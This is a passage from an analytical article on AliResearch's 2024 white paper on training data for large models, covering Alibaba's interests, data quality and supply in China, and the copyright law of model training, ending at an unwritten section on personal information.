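# AliResearch (阿里研究院) white papers on generative AI and large models

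## AliResearch and its reports on large models

AliResearch (阿里研究院, the Alibaba Research Institute) is the in-house think tank of Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. It works on technology policy, especially rules for data and algorithms, and since 2023 it has written about large models (大模型), the usual Chinese term for language and multimodal models trained on very large datasets. The *White Paper on Training Data for Large Models* (*大模型训练数据白皮书*, May 2024; "the white paper"), by Fu Hongyu (傅), Wang Zheng (王) and colleagues, is the fullest statement of its views. It discusses how China should supply large models with data and how far the law should restrict that supply.

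AliResearch says on the white paper's closing pages that it works from Alibaba's own businesses and cases, in line with the group's "user first, AI driven" strategy. It has three research centres. The Data Economy Research Centre studies policy on data flows between firms and across borders, data security, the treatment of data as an asset, and training data for models. The AI Governance Research Centre covers AI risk, the safety of large models, open and closed models, and the expansion of Chinese models abroad. It says it takes a "technically rational" view of risk, meaning that it pays attention to the trade-off between development and safety. The AI Industry Research Centre studies chips, models, computing infrastructure, energy use, evaluation and industrial cases.

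Officials are the main audience. The governance and industry centres both say they advise on making and carrying out policy, and the data and governance centres openly offer the view of a technology company.

Fu runs two of the three centres, data economy and AI governance. According to a biography from the University of Hong Kong (HKU), he is also head researcher of Alibaba's science and technology ethics committee, holds an adjunct post at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and a research post at Tsinghua University, and co-wrote an expert draft of an AI law for China. He argues for more training data and also leads the work on the models' risks, which may help explain why the white paper treats data supply and regulation as one problem.

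Alibaba has a direct stake in the answers. It trains the Qwen models (通义千问, Tongyi Qianwen) and, through Alibaba Cloud, sells customers the computing power to run them. In China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, describes the Qwen family as open-source at every scale and in every modality. Alibaba can give models away and still earn money from cloud sales. At a summit in Dubai in February 2026, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, argued that firms which only develop models have trouble earning money from open ones, and that "full-stack" companies, which also own the layers underneath, have the advantage (Alibaba, *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*, 2026). In May 2026, Alibaba launched a new flagship model, Qwen3.7-Max, together with a chip of its own and a cloud platform it had rebuilt for AI agents (Alibaba,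 2026).

When the white paper was new, more than 300,000 companies already had access to Qwen, according to Liu (2024) in *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI*, and Alibaba had cut the price of calling the model by 97 per cent over the previous year. Alibaba's costs fall when a rule makes training data cheaper or easier to get, and it sells more cloud computing when its model spreads. These interests don't make AliResearch wrong, but its claims about law or technology need independent support where they suit Alibaba. Its reports of Alibaba's own practice are first-hand, but outsiders can't easily check them.

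### The white paper

The first printing of the white paper has 24 numbered pages of text. The credits begin with an expert committee of three: An Xiaopeng, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud; Yuan Yuan, then executive vice-president of AliResearch; and Song Zhigang, head of the Digital China Research Institute (Fujian).

傅 and colleagues begin with two state policies. The first is a set of opinions from the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council on building basic institutions for data. It belongs to a line of Chinese policy that treats data as a "factor of production" (数据要素), an economic input on a par with land, labour or capital. The second is the "Data Elements ×" action plan for 2024 to 2026, which seventeen departments, including the National Data Administration, issued jointly. The plan calls for high-quality corpora (collections of text or other training material)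 and basic scientific datasets for developing large models. 傅 and colleagues adopt the language of these policies when they argue that large models are the shortest path to releasing the value of data. This helps a company think tank because it presents a developer's wish for more data as a way to meet a goal the state has already set.

Eight chapters follow. The first gives the reasons for prioritizing data, and the second sorts the kinds of data that models need. The third discusses what "high quality" means. The fourth covers synthetic data, which a model, algorithm or simulator produces, and takes up eight pages, a third of the text. The fifth, on the law of training data, is only two pages long, though its argument would change the most for authors and publishers. The sixth compares American and Chinese public data, the seventh gives examples from Alibaba, and the eighth is a page of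 recommendations.

### Who wrote which report

AliResearch's publications are hard to identify because its people sometimes sign as "Alibaba Group". The white paper, for example, names Alibaba Group, Alibaba Cloud Intelligence Group and the Digital China Research Institute (Fujian) as its three writing bodies and does not list AliResearch. AliResearch's involvement shows only in Yuan's job title, in Fu's posts, and in the pages at the front and back where it introduces itself and gives its contact details. That is enough to treat the white paper as AliResearch's work.

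Gu Dengchen is a second case. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案（征求意见稿）*, a draft on global AI governance from a Tsinghua University institute (清华大学人工智能国际治理研究院) and Alibaba Group (阿里巴巴集团), names him first among its authors and gives his affiliation only as "Alibaba Group". Its reference list includes a January 2024 article by Gu on American AI governance, with AliResearch as the publisher. "Alibaba Group" on a title page therefore neither rules out AliResearch's involvement nor shows it, so such a report is best called Alibaba's.

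The same goes for the company's yearly governance reports. 环球网's *阿里发布AIGC白皮书 AI发展要“防火墙+天花板”双管齐下* (2023) covers the release of the 2023 report, on AI-generated content, which Alibaba Group published with the China Electronics Standardization Institute after a first AI white paper in 2022. Liu describes the next report, which the same two organizations published in December 2024. AliResearch probably contributed to at least the 2022 and 2023 reports, because HKU's biography of Fu lists two reports with very similar titles, *Sustainable Development and Governance of AI* and *Generative AI Development and Governance*. The titles don't match exactly, however, and the biography gives no dates or co-authors.

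Deloitte's *公共云优先打造智能时代的开放创新基础设施*, which argues for buying public cloud computing as the infrastructure of AI, does not appear to be AliResearch's work. It credits only staff from Alibaba Cloud and the consultancy Deloitte. A footnote cites a 2021 white paper by an Alibaba Cloud unit, AliResearch and Deloitte, so AliResearch is credited on joint work with these partners when it contributes. However, the first person on the Alibaba Cloud list, the senior cloud executive An Xiaopeng, is also the first name on the expert committee of the white paper on training data.

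The latest report comes from ModelScope, a platform for sharing open models that Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation started in November 2022. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* for a think-tank programme of the World Internet Conference. Its editorial board includes a Yuan Yuan, and its writing team includes a Wang Zheng. Both names also appear in the white paper's credits, but these may be different people, since the names are listed without affiliations and neither is rare.

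| Date | Report (titles in English) | Issuing bodies | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | *White Paper on AIGC Governance and Practice* | Alibaba Group; China Electronics Standardization Institute | Risks of AI-generated content and ways to manage them | 环球网 |
| May 2024 | *White Paper on Training Data for Large Models* | Alibaba Group; Alibaba Cloud; Digital China Research Institute (Fujian). AliResearch's by its staff and closing pages | Supply, quality and regulation of training data | 傅 and colleagues |
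| Between July and September 2024, from the events it mentions | *Global AI Governance and China's Approach* (draft for comment) | Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance; Alibaba Group | International rules for AI and China's part in them | 清华大学人工智能国际治理研究院、阿里巴巴集团 |
| September 2024 | *Public Cloud First* | Alibaba Cloud; Deloitte | Public cloud as the infrastructure for AI | Deloitte |
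| December 2024 | *Large Model Technology Development and Governance Practice Report* | Alibaba; China Electronics Standardization Institute | Safety and governance across a model's life cycle | Liu |
| April 2026 | *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* | ModelScope | Open models, their users and their governance | Dai and colleagues |

This partial list omits *AI Security as A Global Public Good*, another title under Fu's name, because its date and co-authors are unknown. The list has no entries for 2025, but AliResearch or Alibaba may have published reports that year. Of the six reports, only the white paper can safely be attributed to AliResearch.

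This matters less for the arguments than one might fear, because the different arms of the company tend to take the same position, sometimes in almost the same words. The 2024 draft by Tsinghua and Alibaba ends with the idea that not developing is the greatest insecurity and the greatest risk. ModelScope's 2026 preface repeats the idea as "stagnation is the greatest insecurity."

### How a large model learns, and from what data

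Much of the white paper's argument depends on how language models are made. 傅 and colleagues use ChatGPT as an example and divide its training into three stages.

The first stage is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large corpus by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the average loss across the corpus. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it, and this stage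 can therefore use enormous amounts of data. The paper lists web pages, books, news, academic papers, dialogue and code. It calls the whole "world knowledge" and labels data of this kind 广, "broad".

After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is not very good at answering questions. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, annotators write questions and correct answers, and the model trains on these examples in the hope that it will handle tasks it has not seen. In the third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank several of the model's answers. Developers commonly train a second model to predict those judgements and then adjust the first one so that its answers score higher. According to the white paper, the aim is for the model to learn which way of saying something is better and to come into line with human values. Both later stages are called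 alignment. They need careful human work far more than large amounts of data, and the label for their data is 齐, "aligned".

The remaining label, 专 ("specialised"), describes a use rather than a training stage. Developers building models for medicine, finance or manufacturing need material from that field, such as industry databases and professional documents, for both pre-training and alignment.

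These labels are rough, but they distinguish shortages that people tend to confuse in policy debate. For example, a government that opens a court archive gives developers more specialised text and some broad text, but no human ratings of a chatbot's answers.

The white paper puts data ahead of algorithms and computing power, and its evidence is the history of OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-1 trained on 4.8 gigabytes of unfiltered data and GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of human-filtered data. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of raw data and kept 570 gigabytes. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then added high-quality human annotation. 傅 and colleagues reason that, since the architecture stayed much the same from the first generation to the fourth, larger and better data must have driven the success. They cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who holds that AI centres on data rather than models.

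Training data grew about 120-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-3, but the figures don't isolate the effect of that growth, because the models grew too. GPT-1 had some 117 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, roughly 1,500 times as many, with a matching rise in computing. The paper's third chapter explains that parameters and training data have to grow together. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released the model, so the claim that it is similar to its predecessors' is partly a guess. The GPT-3 figures better support a narrower point about data selection. OpenAI discarded nearly 99 per cent of the 45 terabytes it had, which suggests that its engineers thought poorly of raw web text.

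## What good training data is and who should supply it

A developer that discards most of its raw text has to decide what to keep. Fu and colleagues doubt that anyone can set a general standard for this in advance, and much of their argument about supply follows from that doubt. They argue that if nobody knows beforehand which data will turn out to be good, many firms should look for it by trial and error, and the state should give them as much material as it can.

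### Judging quality before training

The argument rests on three uncertainties. One is which types of data models need, since that changes with the tasks people set. Around 2020 Google built Meena, a chatbot meant to hold a coherent conversation, so dialogue counted as the best data. Developers then decided that understanding long passages mattered more and turned to books and research papers. When reasoning became the goal, they favored program code, which is full of if-then conditions, and textbooks, which set out mathematical arguments step by step. Models for particular industries need other kinds of data. An advertising model can learn from pairs of similar-looking pictures that people have matched, and a self-driving system needs recordings of how human drivers handle rare events.

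The form of the data is uncertain too. As models became able to read longer inputs, developers moved from snippets of code that do one job to whole repositories, which can teach a model how the parts of a program fit together. They also moved from school textbooks to university ones. Because developers can rework raw records or generate synthetic data, material that is currently useless may become useful within a year.

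Developers also have to decide how to combine their data. Fu and colleagues distinguish data mixing, the proportions drawn from each source, from the data curriculum, the order in which the model trains on them. There is no known formula for either. One group of researchers fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples, a mix of highly rated posts from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit and handwritten questions and answers, and got very good alignment results. Fu and colleagues report that a model generally learns a skill better if it trains on basic material first instead of going straight to the target material.

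Fu and colleagues accept that people can judge quality beforehand within a single type of data. Peer reviewers have already filtered journals, and editors Wikipedia. For ordinary web pages, developers rate a small sample by hand, train a model on the ratings and use it to score the rest. But with specialised industrial data, developers can often find out how useful it is only by training a model on it. They conclude that "high quality" is mostly a subjective judgement, and that an official standard can at most help people compare data of the same type.

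AliResearch's example on size is C4, a dataset that Google made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The white paper puts Common Crawl at 400 terabytes and C4 at 305 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the size, yet models trained on C4 perform better. Cleaning accounts for only part of the difference in size, because Google's researchers also used a single monthly crawl and kept only English text. The example is a little awkward for the argument because crude rules set in advance, such as dropping very short pages and repeated passages, improved the data considerably, though they couldn't rank the text that remained.

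Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus*, ran a more controlled test on Chinese text. They had one of Alibaba's Qwen2 models score a million samples from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a smaller model to imitate the scores, and discarded everything below 3. They then trained a two-billion-parameter model on the filtered text and another on the same amount of text drawn at random from the unfiltered pool. After about 45,000 training steps, the model trained on filtered text scored well above the other on two exams of knowledge in Chinese, so here, too, a standard chosen in advance worked. Yu and colleagues also tried textbook-like passages that a model had written from encyclopedia entries, forum answers and technical blogs. Although these passages covered many topics at length, they raised accuracy only slightly above the random sample, which would have been hard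 to predict from inspecting them. Fu and colleagues therefore seem right about ranking good data but too sweeping about keeping out bad data.

Fu and colleagues illustrate the ordering of training data with SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages built by DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute. Its engineers started from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and continued its pre-training before fine-tuning it. In the first stage they kept only documents in English, Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian. In the second they trained on selected text in languages with far less material, including Khmer, Lao, Malay and Burmese, and enlarged the model's vocabulary. The reasoning is that a model that has learned general patterns from languages with plenty of text needs less text to learn one with little. Fu and colleagues give no scores and don't compare SeaLLM with a model trained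 on all the languages at once, so readers can't tell from this case whether the ordering helped.

### Is Chinese text too scarce?

SeaLLM is also relevant to the broader claim that a shortage of Chinese text is not an important constraint on Chinese models. English accounts for 59.8 per cent of the world's websites and Chinese for 1.3 per cent. Fu and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, for two reasons. First, much of what a model needs to know is objective fact, which holds in any language, so good machine translation can fill gaps. Second, training methods can compensate, because introducing languages in a well-chosen order lets a model learn the features of a language with little text.

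The point about translation is strong for mathematics, science and code, but weaker for facts rarely written down in English, such as how a provincial court interprets a contract. The point about training methods relies on evidence from languages much smaller than Chinese, which was one of the languages that had plenty of data in SeaLLM's first stage.

The 1.3 per cent is a poor measure because it counts websites, not text. In *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用*, Wang and Zhi (2024) of CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry, put Chinese at 4.8 per cent of Common Crawl. They report that the website share was 4.3 per cent in 2013 and link its fall to the move of 900 million Chinese users to mobile apps. Many app owners shut out search engines and visitors without accounts to protect their data so, on this account, a great deal of Chinese text exists that outsiders can't collect.

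The data they can collect is often bad. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), four of whom work at Alibaba, sampled the Chinese part of Common Crawl for *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* and used a program to find the most common strings of characters. They then sorted strings of three or more Chinese characters into normal content and five kinds of "pollution", including pornography and gambling. Weighted by frequency, pollution made up 79.52 per cent of these strings in the 2026 crawl. The share was 35.35 per cent in 2021, 62.90 in 2023 and 34.83 in 2024.

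Four-fifths probably overstates the share of Chinese pages that are spam. Spam pages repeat long phrases, so counting recurring strings tends to exaggerate them, and the polluted categories include harmless items such as "watch online" and the name of a popular game. The comparison of eleven open collections is more useful. The polluted share ranged from 0.50 per cent in WuDao, a curated Chinese corpus, to 83.38 per cent in the Chinese part of OSCAR, a multilingual one. In mC4, the multilingual version of C4, it was 25.41 per cent, mostly gambling, so Google's approach worked badly for Chinese. Five collections with more careful sourcing or filtering stayed below 1 per cent.

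Chinese developers have nevertheless found enough text, in Chinese or other languages, to train very large models. Li, Feng and Huang (2025) argue in *Breaking through “data bottleneck” of AI large models* that China has too little good text, but they also report that DeepSeek trained its first language model on about 2 trillion tokens and its third version on 14.8 trillion. *Common Corpus* (2025), a paper on an open training collection, reports that Alibaba trained even its smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 36 trillion. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues count twelve Chinese organisations that had trained models of at least 500 billion parameters by September 2026, against six American ones. They add that models from both countries top common benchmarks at that size.

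That is good evidence that scarce Chinese text hasn't stopped Chinese firms from building strong general models. It doesn't show how much better those models would be in Chinese if they were trained on more Chinese text. Finding out would require training the same model with more and with less of it, and neither Fu and colleagues nor the writers who disagree with them offer such a test. Yu and colleagues, who say that the shortage often limits performance, point out that most prominent Chinese models rely on proprietary data. The shortage is therefore a bigger problem for a university group that depends on open corpora than for Alibaba.

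Fu and colleagues are more concerned about data in general. They write in their chapter on regulation that insufficient training data has to some extent kept Chinese models from catching up. This is consistent with their claim about Chinese text if developers lack good data of every kind, not Chinese text in particular, but quoting only the claim about Chinese text would misrepresent the paper.

On the worldwide shortage, the white paper cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that high-quality language data such as books and papers might run out before 2024. The white paper came out after that date. Li and colleagues read the same forecast as giving 2024 as the earliest possible date, and report that Epoch AI later said high-quality text would run out between 2026 and 2032.

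### Text that carries Chinese values

The one exception to Fu and colleagues' optimism is Chinese-values corpora, which they consider both very important and scarce. Because a large model learns the distribution of its training text, they expect it to take on some of the writers' outlook. Translation can't help, because an accurate translation of an American editorial still carries American values. They want more classical Chinese, e-books on traditional culture and articles from mainstream media, which in China means mainly outlets under Party or state control. They say China has digitised less than 30 per cent of its ancient books. Wang and Zhi give the same percentage and estimate that there are about 200,000 titles in 500,000 editions.

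Fu and colleagues end their chapter on public data with an explanation for this scarcity that is surprising in a paper written for officials. They write that China relies too much on deletion to govern online content, which has left the web with little good public text that carries Chinese values. The claim takes up one sentence and comes with no figures or examples, but it is plausible. Jernite and colleagues list Qinglang, a long-running campaign to clean up the Chinese internet, among the forces that shape training data. Wang and Zhi instead attribute lost text to China's lack of a long-term archive like Common Crawl, and none of these writers tries to separate the two causes. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers keep some harmful samples and label them as unsafe, rather than delete them all, so that a model learns to recognise the danger.

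The argument about distributions is reasonable for pre-training, but developers also shape a model's values afterwards, through alignment. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *CVC*, compiled more than 250,000 value rules from a framework of twelve core Chinese values. They used the rules to write scenarios on six sensitive themes, including surrogacy and suicide. Seven widely used models chose the options built from the rules in over 70.5 per cent of cases, and five Chinese annotators' answers matched the corpus 87.5 per cent of the time. Existing models may therefore already lean towards such values when given a choice. But these results are weak evidence of how the models would write about Chinese history unprompted, which is closer to what worries Fu and colleagues.

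They present this as a matter of cultural diversity. Li and colleagues use harsher terms. They fear models will become weapons for steering public opinion and want China to quickly gain control of the discourse around Chinese corpora.

### Public data in the United States and China

Fu and colleagues think China also underuses government data. They say China defines public data more broadly than the United States does, counting whatever administrative bodies at every level collect in their work, but opens much less of it.

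| Data | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Anyone can download records without registering; surface temperatures go back to 1951 | Individual users must register, and can select at most seven days of hourly surface observations |
| Court judgments | Federal and local courts publish them and offer an interface for programs | Courts posted over 23 million in 2020 and 3 million in 2023 (to December) |
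| Medicine | The National Institutes of Health offers 139 databases with graded access, including over 300,000 annotated CT images | Very little medical imaging or genome data is open |
| Open datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data | English is the basis of comparison | Chinese datasets number 11 per cent of the English ones |

The court figures are the most revealing because they show a change within China. Court postings fell by 87 per cent in three years. Fu and colleagues add that a new national database of judgments, due in January 2024, would be open only to court staff on an internal network.

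The comparisons between the countries are looser. American federal courts publish their opinions for free but charge by the page for many other filings, so they are less open than the white paper suggests. The 11 per cent figure probably understates what Chinese developers share, because Hugging Face is an American site and they also publish on Alibaba's ModelScope. It also doesn't account for the size or quality of the datasets.

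Public data also matters more for some models than for others. Fu and colleagues cite The Pile, an 825-gigabyte English corpus from the open-source group EleutherAI, in which four of the 22 parts came from government sources such as PubMed, an index of medical research. They say Qwen's Chinese text came mainly from the question-and-answer site Zhihu and two services of the search company Baidu, with very little from government. A general model can evidently do without much official data, but this is harder for a legal or medical model because courts and hospitals hold records that nobody else has.

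More open-data websites won't necessarily help. Wang and Zhi count 243 Chinese government platforms in July 2024, up from three in 2012, and describe much of their data as sparse, coarse and out of date. Some platforms cut off data without explanation.

### Who should supply the data

Fu and colleagues would divide the work between government and "social forces", meaning companies, universities and other organisations outside government. They want government to open all the public data it can without deciding beforehand how people will use it. Firms should experiment at their own expense with data mixtures and training orders until they find recipes that work. Buyers should pay for data by contract, based on its effect on a model rather than its volume. In support, they cite the economist Xu Chenggang, who holds that such breakthroughs need free exploration and independent research rather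 than direct state intervention.

Payment by results is hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' own point about mixing datasets. If a developer combines ten datasets, it would have to train the model again without one of them to find out what that dataset contributed, and the answer might change if another were missing too. Ten datasets allow 1,024 combinations, and a single large training run is already very expensive. The seller also usually can't see the results that determine its payment. A contract could tie payment to a rough measure, such as the score of a small test model, but Fu and colleagues don't discuss such a measure.

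Fu and colleagues want publicly funded institutions to make media archives and the National Library's e-books, historical works and journals available soon for training foundation models, at a fee that only recovers costs. This would give developers, including Alibaba, valuable text cheaply. Fu and colleagues admit that companies are reluctant to share specialised knowledge for commercial reasons, but their closing recommendations don't require the big platforms to open any of their data.

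Li and colleagues share much of this diagnosis but reach a different conclusion. They want a national corpus platform with a public-interest mission that would collect, clean and distribute data and earn some income from data products. A central body would set standards and keep a catalogue, while several regional platforms would store and process the material. The National Data Administration could run the platform or delegate the job to a state institute, regional authorities or the telecom operators. The platform could spare firms from repeatedly collecting the same text. But it would also have to decide what to clean and how, and Fu and colleagues think nobody can make that judgement for everyone.

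The white paper had a documented but limited influence on this article. Li and colleagues cite it in a footnote where they call for corpora that reflect Chinese values, but they don't discuss its claim that a shortage of Chinese text matters little. They cite a 2023 AliResearch text, *中美大模型的竞争之路：从训练数据讲起*, for the complaint that Chinese firms keep their training data to themselves.

It is less clear whether Wang and Zhi drew on the white paper. Their article appeared later, uses the same figures of 59.8, 1.3, 30 and 11 per cent, and in places has nearly the same wording, for instance on keeping a reserve of real data in case synthetic data goes wrong. They credit Alibaba with disclosing where Qwen's Chinese text came from but never name the white paper. They may have borrowed from it, or both texts may have drawn on an earlier one. They use the material to make a different point, however,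 listing the small share of Chinese text first among China's problems. Their remedies are closer to those of Fu and colleagues: open public data, market mechanisms for sharing and more use of synthetic data, along with digitising books and unlocking data held in apps.

Official policy has also moved towards supplying more data, though in a more managed way than the simpler, more open approach Fu and colleagues had asked for. In *关于加快公共数据资源开发利用的意见* (2024), the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council encouraged local authorities to try "authorised operation", under which selected bodies process public data and offer products made from it. Jernite and colleagues describe a shift in aim from opening data for transparency to making it economically valuable. Commercial users can expect to pay, while use for the public benefit stays free.

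Officials have gone directly against the white paper's advice on standards. *国家数据标准体系建设指南* (2024), a government guide to data standards, set a target of more than 30 national standards by the end of 2026 and included training datasets among the subjects. By November 2025 the national committee on data standards had issued four technical documents on high-quality datasets, according to the China Electronics Standardization Institute (2025). But the official idea of quality leaves room for trial and error. The National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), published in draft in April, proposed combining checks on the data with feedback from models that use it, which is close to the view that training is the real test. The draft also provides for nationwide recognition of each evaluation and for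 a national management platform with data stored in many places, similar to what Li and colleagues want. The final version followed in June and keeps the work on standards and mutual recognition, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026).

Two of the white paper's proposals closely resemble parts of the State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025, which Georgetown University's CSET has translated. The State Council wants publicly funded projects to release their copyrighted content lawfully, and it encourages compensation for data according to the value it contributes. Others were making similar proposals, so the resemblance isn't evidence that officials took the ideas from AliResearch.

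Officials mostly report progress by volume. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reports more than 100,000 high-quality datasets and 890 petabytes at the end of 2025. By August 2026 the figures had risen to more than 126,000 datasets and 1,815 petabytes (GDN Online, 2026). The later volume is about 4,500 times the size Fu and colleagues give for Common Crawl. These totals don't show how much of the material is text, who can use it or whether any model improved, and the comparison with C4 is a reason not to judge data by size. At a meeting in Xiamen in November 2026, National Data Administration officials acknowledged that model companies now ask whether data is the right kind, good enough and sufficient, rather than whether it exists (People's Daily, *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设*, 2026).

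## Copyright, personal information and where to regulate

Fu and colleagues think the law should seldom prevent developers from training on data. They make one claim about copyright and another about personal information, and use both to propose that the state restrict less of what goes into training and deal with harm when a finished model causes it.

### The copyright argument

Fu and colleagues argue that training should count as fair use (合理使用) or fall under a statutory licence (法定许可) because it is a transformative use, one that serves a different purpose from the original work and does not replace it. In their account, developers use a novel to teach a model general patterns and basic abilities, much as schools give pupils broad knowledge, and not to enjoy it as a reader would or to copy and distribute it in competition with the author.

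The choice between fair use and a statutory licence affects whether authors are paid. In both cases the developer needs no permission, so the author can't refuse. Under fair use the developer also pays nothing. A statutory licence normally requires payment, so someone has to set a rate, collect the money and work out whose works went into the model. China already has a licence of this kind for textbooks used in compulsory education, which lets publishers include short works and extracts without permission but requires them to pay. This weakens the comparison with schooling, since even educational use can require payment. The white paper's legal chapter leaves the choice open, while its closing recommendations mention only fair use.

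Li Mingxuan, a legal scholar at Renmin University, favours fair use in *On Fair Use of Training Data for Large Language Models* (2025), which deals with property interests in data generally. Li argues that developers can't realistically buy permission from every rights holder, because there are so many of them and uses of data are so hard to trace. Li also argues that a statutory licence or collective management would cost a lot to run and bring rights holders little money. Li would limit fair use to public data and pre-training, and let rights holders opt out by technical means. Fu and colleagues propose none of these limits, though they say that developers already avoid crawling past technical barriers, buy some databases from rights holders and use licensed open datasets.

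### What the statutes allow

Article 24 of China's Copyright Law lists thirteen cases in which people may use a work without permission or payment. The last covers other cases laid down in laws or administrative regulations. Training a model isn't on the list. Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin, of the law firm Jincheng Tongda, apply the article to training in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (2026). To qualify, a use must be one of the listed cases, must not interfere with the normal use of the work and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. In their view, training fails the first requirement, which makes the other two irrelevant.

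In American law, by contrast, judges can excuse a use that no statute mentions, after weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The white paper's reasoning fits that system much better than China's. In 2011 the Supreme People's Court told Chinese judges they could weigh similar factors in special cases where innovation and commercial development required it. Cai and Qiu report that lawyers disagree about whether this lets judges go beyond the Chinese list or only helps them apply it.

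Fu and colleagues also ask officials to remove institutional obstacles to using copyrighted corpora. It is hard to see what obstacles would remain if training were already fair use, so their argument is more convincing as a proposal to change the law than as a description of current law.

The EU and Japan both created their exceptions through legislation, which supports new legislation in China but not reading an exception into the existing list. Both also attached conditions. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. Research organisations have a separate exception without this opt-out. Japan permits uses that are not meant for enjoying the thoughts or feelings a work expresses, which is almost exactly the white paper's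 first premise, but it excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the owner. Fu and colleagues mention that the EU exemption has conditions without saying what they are, and do not mention Japan's condition.

### What courts have decided

Chinese courts have treated developers more leniently than Article 24 would suggest. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website liable for pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, that its users could generate. The court awarded 10,000 yuan and ordered further safeguards such as keyword filters. The site relied on another company's model, and the court didn't assess the training.

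The Hangzhou Internet Court went further that September and held a platform liable for helping its users infringe copyright. The users had uploaded Ultraman pictures to train LoRA models, small add-ons that make a general image model produce a particular character or style. The court awarded 30,000 yuan and ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and the add-on, but refused to order the deletion of all related data. It held that training could be fair use if there was no evidence that the developer aimed to use a work's original expression, affected the work's normal use or unreasonably harmed the owner.

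That is close to the white paper's argument. *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, by the law firm CMS, calls the case the first Chinese judgment to treat training as fair use. But the judgment's authority is limited. Cai and Qiu point out that the appeal court, which upheld the result in December 2024, expressly declined to review the fair use question because the plaintiff had appealed on other grounds.

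Shanghai courts took a different approach in a case about a user who extracted more than twenty pictures of Medusa, a character from the animated series *斗破苍穹*, trained two LoRA models on them and sold the models. According to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the Jinshan District court held in November 2025 that the user had copied the character while extracting the pictures and throughout training. The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the finding of infringement in April 2026 but changed the reasoning. It held that using a work in training becomes infringing copying only when the model produces something substantially similar to the work, because only then can other people perceive it. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) also reports that the court cleared the platform.

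This could help developers more than a fair use ruling, because a developer whose model never reproduces a work would need no exception for training. But developers normally also store the works in a dataset, and those are ordinary copies regardless of what the model retains.

None of these defendants had pre-trained a general model on works it had collected itself. Four illustrators brought a case closer to that in 2024, when they sued the developers of the image generator Trik for training on their pictures. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) described the case as still pending before the Beijing Internet Court.

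The white paper presented the question as settled in 2024, but more than two years later the Supreme People's Court left it open in its first general guidance on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), published on 7 September. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, explained that opinions differed too widely (China Youth Daily, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, 2026). Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则* (2026) summarises the two positions from the court's commentary. Supporters of an exception compared training to human learning and said that asking scattered owners for permission one by one would cost far too much. Opponents replied that models can sometimes reproduce works or generate competing ones, that commercial training may deserve different treatment, and that the existing rules leave no room for an exception.

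The opponents' point about reproduction follows from how training works. When a passage appears many times in the corpus, a model can improve its predictions by memorizing it. The model may then be able to reproduce a song's lyrics, even if its developers wanted it to learn only general patterns.

Courts abroad have reached different conclusions. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and that this was copying not covered by the EU's text-and-data-mining exception. The same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model that doesn't store the works is not an infringing copy of them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) lists another German ruling, which accepted that a non-profit organisation's dataset fell within the exception.

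American judges have focused more on purpose and market harm. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, a judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the same month, Meta won because the authors had shown too little harm to their market, but the judge warned that better evidence could change the result. EconoTimes' October 2026 *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depend on their own facts. A third judge rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where Ross had used legal summaries to build a competing research tool. That decision was on appeal in February 2026.

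The premise that training doesn't replace the original works is fairly safe for a model that learns grammar from a novel, but weak for one that a company builds to compete with the publisher whose texts it used.

### Does training depend on personal information?

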